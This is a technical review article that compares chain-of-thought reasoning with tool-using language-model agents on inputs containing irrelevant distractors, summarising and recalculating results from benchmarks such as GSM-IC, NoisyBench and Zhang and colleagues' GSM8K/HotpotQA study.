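# Chain-of-thought reasoning versus tool-using agents under distraction

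## Chain-of-thought reasoning, tool-using agents and distractors

Chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use are two ways of getting a large language model to solve problems that take several steps. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text before it, called its context. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its working before it answers. With tools, it can also send part of the work to another program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and use the result.

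Developers add tools because they expect better answers, but *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) and *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found models doing better without tools when the input contained distractors. A distractor is text that does not help solve the task and may mislead the model.

### Chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that leads to the final answer. The method changed only the prompt, placing eight worked examples with their steps written out before a new question. The model then wrote out its own steps in answering. This more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Small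 models did not improve and tended to write fluent but nonsensical steps.

Two control tests suggest that chain of thought improves accuracy because the model writes out the steps before answering. Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps in one test, and write the steps after the answer in the other. In both, accuracy was about the same as without any chain of thought. Newer models no longer need the worked examples, since their developers train them to reason at length before answering. "Reasoning alone" means chain of thought with no tools.

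An obvious weakness of chain-of-thought reasoning is that the model has to do its own arithmetic and supply its own facts. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from one model and found that 46% of the chains were nearly right except for a small mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. A calculator should correct some of these mistakes.

### The tool-calling loop

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, used an early calculator of this kind. Whenever the model wrote an expression in a special notation, a program automatically calculated the result and inserted it in place of whatever the model would have written after the equals sign.

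*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the more flexible loop that today's agents derive from. The model alternated between a thought, an action and an observation. For example, the thought might be that the model needs the date of a battle, the action a Wikipedia search, and the observation the opening sentences of the page. The model then wrote its next thought with all of this in its context.

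Early results were mixed. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% for chain of thought. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%, though a two-point difference on one model is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand, and the results showed a trade-off in which ReAct invented fewer facts but had more ways to go off course. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering, and another 47% were reasoning errors, against 16% for chain of thought.

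ReAct's actions were lines of text that the model had picked up from a few examples. Developers now train models to write their requests in a fixed, machine-readable form, a practice known as function calling. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describe essentially the same procedure:

1. The developer sends the model a question together with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, purpose and permitted inputs. The list takes up space in the context.
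2. The model either answers or emits a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. An ordinary program reads the request and runs the tool. The model never runs anything itself.
4. The program puts the result into the context and passes the whole record back to the model.
5. The model continues from there, with another call or with its answer.

A tool-using agent is a model that runs in this loop until it answers. A turn is one round of the loop, in which the model writes something or calls one or more tools and receives the results. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and the developer sees only the outcome, but the steps are the same.

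Tool-using agents also reason. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to call tools during their chain of thought, according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*. The comparison is therefore between a model that has only its own reasoning and the same model with tools added.

### One problem, solved both ways

In a sample problem on Hugging Face's GSM8K dataset page, *Grade School Math 8K*, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The task is to find how many she sold in all.

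When the model uses reasoning alone, it works through the problem in one stretch of text. It writes that half of 48 is 24, so Natalia sold 24 clips in May, then adds 48 and 24 and answers 72.

With a calculator, the model sends the expression 48/2 on its first turn, and the program returns 24. On the second turn the model sends 48+24 and gets 72, and on the third it answers. It could also save a turn by sending 48+48/2. The calculator does one division and one addition, but the model still has to find the 48, work out what "half as many" refers to, and keep track of the fact that the question covers both months. Using the calculator also requires it to write valid calls and recognise that 24 is not yet the answer.

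Few developers would give a model a calculator for problems like these. Anthropic advises against tools when the model can answer from its training alone, or when the task is a single question with nothing to run. Researchers like such problems because every step is easy to check, but when they build a test on them, they are testing tools on questions where tools help little.

Zhang and colleagues' altered version of the problem adds the sentence "Marcus sold clips to a different group of customers last summer." The answer is still 72, because the question is about Natalia. Both methods have to ignore the added sentence, and the calculator doesn't help with that. If the sentence had said that Marcus sold 30 clips in April, a model that wrongly counted them would send 48+24+30 to the calculator and get back 102, which is correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. A model reasoning alone could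 make the same mistake, so the comparison has to test whether one method makes it more often than the other.

### Kinds of distractor

Distractors differ in how closely they resemble the material that the model needs.

| Kind | Example for the clips problem |
|---|---|
| Random text | A page about a cathedral, or part of an unrelated chat |
| Topical background | "Clips are commonly sold in bulk during seasonal events." |
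| Parallel person or event | "Sarah sold clips during a separate event." |
| Hedged rumour | "Some say the May sales might be about half." |
| Hard negative | Marcus sold clips to 30 friends in April and twice as many in May |

Lee and colleagues used random documents and random chat histories, and the three quoted sentences come from Zhang and colleagues. A hard negative is a distractor made to closely resemble the question or its evidence, so the term overlaps with the others. Zhang and colleagues class their parallel sellers as hard negatives, but their rules for generating background, parallel and hedged sentences forbade any numbers. The sentence about Sarah's sales therefore gives no figure that a model could add to Natalia's total. These distractors are milder than the one in the last row, and the rumour about May is also true.

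Zhang and colleagues also count a paraphrase of the real evidence as a distractor, for example "In April, Natalia's clip sales reached 48 units." A model that relies on this redundant sentence still gets the right answer. If anything, the sentence helps, since the original leaves open whether each friend bought just one clip. Their scoring nonetheless treats the added sentences as noise. When one small model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned alone, paraphrases cut its score for citing the right evidence from 89.8 to 19.4, while its accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 84.4%. Much of the drop in the evidence score is probably due to the labels, which penalise a model for citing the paraphrase even though it is true. Any average across these variants therefore mixes the effects of misleading text and repetition.

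Extra text can also help a model. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small Llama model had to complete a sentence about the language spoken in Argentina, and its top candidates included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russian in Russia before it made the model more likely to answer "Spanish". Lee and colleagues screened their distractors for such accidental help and removed 2.7% of their dataset.

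Distractors also differ in their source. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes user noise from tool noise. Users ramble, contradict themselves and include irrelevant details. Tools return wrong facts, misleading content or pages of padding. Tools can also fail outright or return incomplete answers, but these failures are not distractors because they withhold information without adding anything misleading.

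Where a distractor enters affects the comparison. A distractor in the original prompt reaches both methods, while one returned by a tool reaches only the agent, so an experiment that corrupts tool results puts only the agent at a disadvantage. That may be realistic, but it tests something different from an experiment that adds Marcus to the prompt.

Models can also handle the same text differently depending on whether it comes from a tool or the user. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same false content either as a tool result or as information from the user. False search results appeared in the final answer 75.4% of the time when they came from the tool and 77.4% when they came from the user. False output from an arithmetic program appeared there 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% when it came from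 the user. The models had tools in only one of the two set-ups, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference.

### Why the comparison matters

Most tests of language models use clean inputs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, pointed out that the standard benchmarks contained only information relevant to the answer, and built a set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. Three years later, Wang and colleagues made much the same criticism of agent benchmarks, most of which provide carefully written instructions and an environment that works as expected. Yang and colleagues added that tests of tool use check whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly, on the assumption that the tool's output is true.

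In real use, a search can return an outdated page or a different person with the same name, and most of a long contract is irrelevant to any one question about it. Such distractors can change which method scores higher, because they don't lower every score by the same amount. Lee and colleagues found that their agent beat the underlying model on clean inputs but lost to it on noisy ones, so a developer who chose between the two on clean scores would have chosen the wrong one for noisy inputs.

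### The argument, premise by premise

The case for reasoning alone under distraction rests on five premises, and each could be true without the conclusion following.

1. **Distractors harm models.** Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences sharply reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found damage both to the choice of reasoning steps and to the sums. But this harm falls on reasoning alone as well. It favours neither method unless the agent suffers more.

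2. **Tool use has a cost of its own.** The model has to write its requests in a set format, read the results and judge when it has finished, and it can go wrong at any of these points. A cost of this kind would show up on clean inputs too, so it could put the agent behind without distractors having anything to do with it.

3. **The tool often adds little.** A model that can halve 48 unaided gains nothing from a calculator. The premise fails wherever the answer depends on something the model cannot know or work out, such as this morning's share price.

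4. **Agents accept false tool results.** If an agent repeats whatever a search returns, a bad page becomes a bad answer. This applies only when the tool returns something false, and a working calculator does not.

5. **Errors carry over from one turn to the next.** Each result stays in the context, and later calls build on it. A chain of thought builds on its own earlier mistakes in the same way, however, so the argument needs errors to do more damage across turns than they do within a single piece of reasoning.

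## How distractors mislead chain-of-thought reasoning

Distractors also lower the accuracy of models that reason without tools. When reasoning alone beats a tool-using agent on noisy problems, it does so because its accuracy drops less. The size of the drop depends on the distractor, the model and how researchers score the answers.

### One irrelevant sentence

In 2023, Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC test set from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one distracting sentence to each problem, just before the question. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of the problem's own numbers. For example, they added "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day" to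 a problem about fairground tickets. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, of which they used a sample of 4,000.

The main model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Its accuracy with chain of thought fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% with the extra sentence. The sentence's topic mattered most, with accuracy at 63.1% when it was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. The size of the number changed accuracy by only about four points.

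Shi and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts an original problem as solved only if the model gets every variant of it right. With about forty variants per problem, the model solved 6 of the 100 using chain of thought. But when they sampled 20 answers to each problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time. The model could still solve nearly all the problems, but the extra sentence made it more likely to go wrong on any one attempt.

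In one example from Shi and colleagues, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model must work out how much she spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. After the researchers added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the 10, but it ignored the fact that each bar lasts two months, even though it had just copied that fact into its reasoning.

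The study also included an early version of the comparison between reasoning and tools. In some runs, the model wrote a short Python program instead of reasoning in words, and an interpreter ran the program to get the answer. On the soap problem, the program calculated Maria's yearly need as 2 × 12 bars, and the interpreter returned $192. The interpreter's arithmetic was correct, but the model had written the wrong formula.

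| Method (Codex) | Original problems | With one irrelevant sentence | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 76% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 66% |
| Chain of thought, majority of 20 answers | 96.0% | 88.1% | 92% |
| Program, majority of 20 answers | 91.0% | 74.6% | 82% |

Distractors reduced accuracy more when the model wrote programs than when it used chain of thought. The gap between the two methods grew from 12 points to 18, and with majority voting from 5 points to 13.5. This is some evidence that distractors hurt tool use more, but it comes from one old model. The 12-point gap on the original problems may also be partly due to how Shi and colleagues chose their 100 problems, since the two methods scored almost the same on a larger set of GSM8K problems (60.3% and 59.8%). The program also ran only once, and the model could not read the output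 and try again, so the experiment did not test an agent.

### Wrong paths and wrong sums

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, by Yang and colleagues, introduces a test set called GSM-DC. It varies the amount of noise to show how the harm grows, which adding a single sentence can't do. A program generates each problem from a graph, where each node is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and each arrow means that one quantity is needed to calculate another. The program picks a path of a chosen length that leads to the answer, attaches a chosen number of extra quantities that are off the path, and turns the whole graph into sentences in shuffled order.

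Because the program has the correct path, it can check the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Path accuracy is the share of problems on which the model uses all the quantities it needs and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct.

Increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen cut step accuracy on five-step problems from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Step accuracy counts a whole problem as failed if any line of the working is wrong. Accuracy on the final answer also fell but stayed relatively high. Each step-accuracy figure is based on 100 problems and could be off by several points, but the drops are much larger than that.

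Yang and colleagues report that distractors reduce accuracy more on longer problems. They model the error rate as proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they give δ as about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second value doesn't fit the accuracies above. It would multiply the error rate by about 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Distractors may well have a larger effect on longer problems, but these exponents don't reliably show how much larger.

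Yang and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on clean problems of up to 15 steps. It got every step right on 82.0% of new clean problems of that length, but on only 35.9% of problems with distractors. Training on heavily distracting problems instead raised accuracy with distractors to 78.0% without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training on lightly distracting problems worked less well and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 15 percentage points. Even the best training helped little on problems of 16 to 22 steps, where step accuracy with distractors rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%. This suggests that the model had learned to ignore distractors in problems of a familiar length, though the study trained only this one model.

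The same experiment gives indirect evidence that distractors also damage arithmetic. On noisy problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained on clean problems had a path accuracy of 41.3% and a step accuracy of 35.9%, so about 13% of its correct paths contained a wrong sum. For a model trained on a mixture of distractors, the share was 2%. This evidence is indirect because it compares two differently trained models on noisy problems, whereas a direct test would compare one model's sums on noisy and clean problems.

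### Longer reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting a model think for longer helps it ignore distractors, using questions that a small child could answer. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but between the opening and the question are one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code.

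Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they gave the model a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) and told it in capitals to use them all. In the natural version, they let the model determine the length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the controlled version can show that longer reasoning causes errors, because in the natural version the reasoning may have run longer because it had already gone wrong.

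With the probability statements, every model was nearly perfect when it reasoned very little or not at all. As the reasoning grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both the natural and controlled versions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell only in the natural version, where with five distractors it dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. Seven of the nine models did worse on their longer answers in the natural version, but only the three Claude models got worse in the controlled one. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, improved with some reasoning. The evidence that extra reasoning itself does harm therefore comes from one developer's 2025 models. It is fairly solid for those models, since their accuracy also fell when the prompt told them they need not use the whole budget.

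Results with the Python snippets were more mixed. Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80% with long reasoning in the controlled version, while OpenAI's o3 improved the longer it reasoned, though from a lower starting point.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. They often started with the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible for exam questions, where nearly every number matters, but fails when most of the prompt is irrelevant.

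Vision-language models show a related pattern. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared reasoning models with their base models. The reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant parts of the picture more often, and did so more often in their wrong answers. Writing out the steps gives a model more chances to treat a distractor as evidence.

Not every distractor has this effect. Gema and colleagues also tried remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and the behaviour of AI models, some of which claimed that most models put the total at 4. Accuracy never fell by more than about two points. On the hardest kinds of GSM-IC problem, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned, so by 2025 the single sentences that had misled Codex in 2023 were no longer very difficult for models to handle.

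Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) found similar resilience in simple logic. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, they gave sixteen open models a four-step chain of rules of the form "if A then B", mixed with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Only some models got worse, and only when there were many distractors. However, the irrelevant rules had random names that never appeared in the real chain, so a model could discard them by matching names. The correct answer was also "True" every time, so a model could score perfectly by always answering "True". In a separate test, a contradiction among the rules made "Indeterminate" the correct answer, and the models without special training in reasoning scored close to zero. The distractor test may therefore overstate how well some of these models were reasoning.

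### NoisyBench

The broadest evidence comes from NoisyBench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in *Lost in the Noise*. It combines eleven existing datasets:

- **Answering from documents:** SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- **Reasoning:** BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).
- **Alignment:** two sets of questions about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
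- **Tool use:** the retail and airline halves of TauBench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent.

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four versions. One has no distractor, and the others add random documents, an unrelated chat history or a hard negative. The document datasets came with their own hard negatives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rest. Most of the distractors are over 12,000 tokens long, except in AIME.

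Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models and reported that average scores fell by about 9% to nearly 80%, although the smallest fall in their results is 7.6%, for Gemini-2.5-Flash with random documents. Hard negatives lowered the average score of all seven models more than either of the other kinds of distractor did.

The effect of distractors varies widely between datasets. Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 70.2 to 35.2 on logic, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics (AIME). The AIME distractors were shorter, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

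These scores also differ from ordinary accuracy because, on most of the datasets, a model gets credit if at least one of several attempts (eight by default) is right. On TauBench, it gets credit only if every attempt succeeds.

The social bias benchmark BBQ asks questions that the text gives no way to answer, such as which of two people did well at school, so the right answer is that nobody can know. In Lee and colleagues' table, hard negatives cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, while random documents lowered the scores only to 90.0 and 87.0. Their text attributes the larger drops to random distractors instead. Some of the hard negatives may also have changed the right answer. In one printed example, the question is which of two parents strictly obeys their husband, and the model answers by citing a story in the distractor where one of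 them accepts her husband's view. If the story does describe this, the model had some grounds for an answer that the benchmark marked wrong.

### The 80% figure

The largest fall, 80.6%, belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. It depends heavily on how Lee and colleagues averaged the eleven scores. They used the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

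H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The harmonic mean is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, so a single score close to zero can pull it down sharply. This model's score on the retail half of TauBench fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is 72% of the 1.74 total for all eleven scores. The harmonic mean falls from 32.4 to 6.3. Without the retail dataset, it falls from 41.5 to 20.3, or 51%.

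The ordinary arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. The same calculation shrinks the falls for the other models too:

| Model, with hard negatives | Arithmetic mean, clean | Arithmetic mean, noisy | Fall | Fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
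| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

The harmonic mean is reasonable for someone who needs a model to be competent at everything. But the 80% figure is poor evidence about reasoning alone, because the dataset behind it tests tool use and has a scoring rule that makes scores near zero likely. A better summary is a loss of between a fifth and a half, which is still serious.

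### Length, uncertainty and attention

Lee and colleagues measured how similar each distractor was to its question by comparing their sentence embeddings, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. Accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens from the least similar group to the most similar.

Longer inputs don't seem to explain the longer reasoning, because the models wrote slightly less when the distractors were longer. Lee and colleagues also mixed different kinds of distractor while holding the total length constant, and the mixtures did more harm than any one kind. So the content of the distractors matters, though neither result rules out some harm from length as well. One weakness of the similarity groups is that they pool random text with hard negatives. The most similar group probably contains mostly hard negatives, which may differ from random text in ways other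 than similarity.

Another test used the natural version of Gema and colleagues' method, which sorts five answers to each question by length. On clean inputs, longer answers were worse on some datasets and better on others. With hard negatives, longer answers were worse on every dataset and for every model tested. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the possibility that hard questions produce both long answers and mistakes, but it doesn't show whether length caused the errors or confusion caused both the longer answers and the errors.

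The models also became less certain. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Entropy rose steadily as Lee and colleagues increased the number of hard negatives from zero to ten. However, their score used only the ten highest values in each answer, and a longer answer has more tokens to draw those ten from. If the answers also grew longer, some of the rise would appear even if the model were no less certain at a typical step.

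In their last analysis, Lee and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. Every earlier token receives a weight, and a higher weight gives the token more influence on that step of the calculation. They ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking on Gema and colleagues' counting questions and compared its right and wrong answers. In the wrong answers, far more of the strong attention went to the distractors.

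Attention to the distractors was correlated with mistakes, but the data don't show that it caused them. The attention could be a result of the error, since a model that has already treated a probability statement as relevant will keep returning to it. Wrong answers may also contain more discussion of the distractors, and a model has to attend to text in order to write about it. The number of distractors could also contribute to the correlation, because a question with five is harder than a question with one and has more irrelevant tokens to attend to. And a model may need to attend closely to a distractor to reject it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

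Showing that attention to distractors causes wrong answers would require an intervention. Researchers could rerun questions that the model gets wrong with its attention to the distractors blocked. If many of the answers became correct, and blocking attention to the same number of other tokens did not help, attention to the distractors would be part of the cause.

Adding or removing the distractor is a simpler intervention, and it shows that irrelevant text changes a model's predictions. *Llama See, Llama Do* placed irrelevant or random text before simple factual sentences for models to complete. In all but one of the models tested, this slightly but reliably lowered the score the model gave the correct next word. The models wrote no reasoning in this test, so distraction can begin before any chain of thought.

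## Whether distractors widen the gap between reasoning alone and tool use

Shi and colleagues compared chain of thought with one-off programs, not agents. Two studies from 2026 tested agents with and without distractors and got conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning alone did far better than agents on grade-school maths, but it was already ahead on clean problems, and its lead shrank when they added distractors. Lee and colleagues' agents did worse than reasoning alone only on noisy inputs.

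### The gap and its amplification

The reasoning-tool gap is the accuracy of reasoning alone minus the accuracy of the tool-using agent, for the same model on the same questions. If *R* is the first accuracy and *T* the second, the gap is *R* − *T*, and a positive gap means that the model does better without tools. Amplification is the amount by which distractors widen the gap. With *R*′ and *T*′ for the accuracies on noisy inputs:

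amplification = (*R*′ − *T*′) − (*R* − *T*) = (*T* − *T*′) − (*R* − *R*′)

The second form is the agent's loss minus the loss for reasoning alone, so amplification is positive only if distractors cost the agent more.

Showing that distractors widen the gap requires comparing scores on clean and noisy questions. Suppose reasoning alone scores 80% on noisy questions and the agent scores 70%. If they scored 90% and 80% on clean questions, the distractors lowered both scores by ten points and the gap stayed the same. If they scored 95% and 75%, the distractors halved the gap. If they scored 85% and 82%, the distractors widened it from 3 points to 10. Reasoning alone is the better choice for a developer with noisy inputs in all three cases, but cleaning up the inputs would narrow the gap only in the last.

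Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, tested models with and without search, but only on questions with noisy search results. They wrote 254 hard factual questions for which a web search tends to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of them correctly without search, but only 11.0% when the researchers put search results into its prompt. GPT-5 rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search, although the questions were already public by then and it may have found the answers online. Of the 16 models with both scores, 13 did better with search. Without a test on clean search results, we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1's loss came from the bad pages or from trouble with search results of any kind.

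### Two test sets with clean and noisy versions

Zhang and colleagues tested questions both with and without distractors. They used 500 GSM8K problems, for which the agent had a calculator, and 357 HotpotQA questions, for which it had tools to search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. Each question has one clean version and four that add topical background, parallel people or events, hedged rumours, or paraphrases of the evidence. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added sentences, which go before and after the real evidence.

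Zhang and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. On GSM8K, reasoning alone beat the agent by 90.7% to 76.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 85.4% to 52.1% for Qwen3-4B and 91.4% to 75.8% for Qwen3-32B. These figures are averages over the clean and noisy versions, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages over the noisy versions. The accuracies for each version are below, with reasoning alone first in each pair.

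| Task and model | Clean | Background | Parallel | Hedged | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2 / 75.4 | 91.0 / 76.0 | 89.2 / 76.6 | 90.4 / 77.8 | 89.8 / 77.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 91.0 / 51.2 | 86.8 / 54.2 | 81.4 / 48.0 | 83.6 / 57.4 | 84.4 / 49.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 94.0 / 77.6 | 92.8 / 76.6 | 89.4 / 73.8 | 89.8 / 73.2 | 91.0 / 77.6 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 / 87.1 | 88.0 / 86.0 | 88.0 / 87.1 | 87.7 / 86.6 | 83.8 / 85.4 |
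| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 75.6 / 74.5 | 76.2 / 73.7 | 73.9 / 70.9 | 74.2 / 71.4 | 73.9 / 71.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.8 / 84.6 | 83.2 / 83.8 | 84.9 / 80.1 | 84.9 / 83.5 | 84.0 / 83.2 |

On GSM8K, parallel people and events did the most damage to reasoning alone for all three models. They cost Qwen3-4B almost ten points.

### What distractors did to the gap

Averaging the four noisy versions and subtracting the clean gap gives the amplification, in percentage points:

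| Task and model | Clean gap | Mean noisy gap | Amplification | Change, reasoning alone | Change, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 17.80 | 13.20 | −4.60 | −3.10 | +1.50 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 39.80 | 31.75 | −8.05 | −6.95 | +1.10 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 16.40 | 15.45 | −0.95 | −3.25 | −2.30 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.85 | 0.57 | −0.28 | −1.12 | −0.84 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 1.12 | 2.80 | +1.68 | −1.05 | −2.73 |
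| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.84 | 1.61 | +2.45 | +0.49 | −1.96 |

On GSM8K, distractors narrowed the gap for every model. Two of the three agents did slightly better with distractors, while reasoning alone always did worse with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tool use over several turns is more vulnerable to distractors than internal reasoning, but these results suggest the opposite. Reasoning alone is still the better choice on these problems, with or without distractors.

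On HotpotQA, the gap widened slightly for the two Qwen models, by 6 of 357 questions for Qwen3-4B and about 9 for Qwen3-32B. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives the amplification figures standard errors of 2.4 to 3.6 points. The true errors are probably somewhat smaller, because every condition used the same questions. Across HotpotQA and GSM8K, the only change that clearly stands out from chance is the 8-point narrowing for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

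Of the individual kinds of distractor, parallel people and events on HotpotQA widened the gap most. With them, Qwen3-32B's agent lost 4.5 points while reasoning alone gained about one, so the gap went from −0.8 to 4.8. This is the most extreme of 24 comparisons, and GPT-4.1-mini's gap didn't change with the same distractors. Still, these distractors would be the most likely to widen the gap, since a search for one person can easily return a sentence about another.

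Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents with clean evidence in place of the noisy text. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, and lowered it by 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini. These agents trailed reasoning alone by 14 to 33 points, so most of the gap on these problems must come from something other than distractors. Zhang and colleagues trace much of it to the tool-calling procedure itself.

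### Why the gap might narrow

The test does not show that a calculator protects a model from distractors, because three of its features could narrow the gap without any such protection.

First, an agent that fails many problems without distractors has fewer right answers to lose. Qwen3-4B lost about 7.6% of its right answers to distractors when it reasoned alone. If its agent had lost the same share, the agent's accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points, and the gap would have narrowed by about 3 points even though the two methods were equally vulnerable. The gap actually narrowed by 8 points, so about 5 remain unexplained. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation explains only about 0.6 points of the 4.6-point narrowing.

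Second, the distractors were mild for arithmetic because they added no numbers that the agent could wrongly enter into the calculator. In Shi and colleagues' problems, the irrelevant sentence did contain a number, and programs fell further behind chain of thought.

Third, the two methods had different prompts. Both prompts warned that some of the numbered passages were noise, but only the agent's prompt described the noise, as "hedged claims, unrelated info, different people/places/times", which closely matches three of the four kinds of distractor. With the same description, reasoning alone might have lost less, and the gap might not have narrowed. The warning could also have hurt on clean problems, where every passage is relevant and a model looking for noise might discard something it needs. Zhang and colleagues print only one prompt for each method, so the clean problems probably came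 with the same warning.

The number of tool calls the agents made doesn't offer a better explanation. Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls when there were distractors, and the extra calls might have corrected some early mistakes. But it made the most calls on the paraphrased problems, where it was less accurate than on clean ones. GPT-4.1-mini was most accurate on the hedged problems, where it made the fewest calls.

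### Gaps on clean inputs in other tests

Gaps on clean questions also appear outside GSM8K. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested six open models on clean questions in five subjects. On questions about financial tables, the models could look up rows and columns and use a calculator, but all six scored 4 to 33 points lower with these tools than by reasoning alone. In mathematics, four did worse with tools, one scored the same and one gained one point. On questions about molecules, where a chemistry program returned the answer outright, every model scored 18 to 48 points higher with tools. So even without distractors, the same six models can have a large gap in either direction, depending on how much of the work the tool does.

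Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested each question with five wordings of the instructions. In mathematics, one model's accuracy with tools varied by 36 points across them. By comparison, no distractor in Zhang and colleagues' test changed an agent's accuracy by more than about 6 points.

Much of this sensitivity arose because the wording affected whether the model called a tool at all. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, and under four of five wordings it called the right tool and answered correctly. When the fifth wording put the molecule before the question, the model tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. The models' built-in function calling made tool use more consistent on the molecule questions, but Qwen3-8B still called a tool on 24% to 84% of the mathematics questions, depending on the wording.

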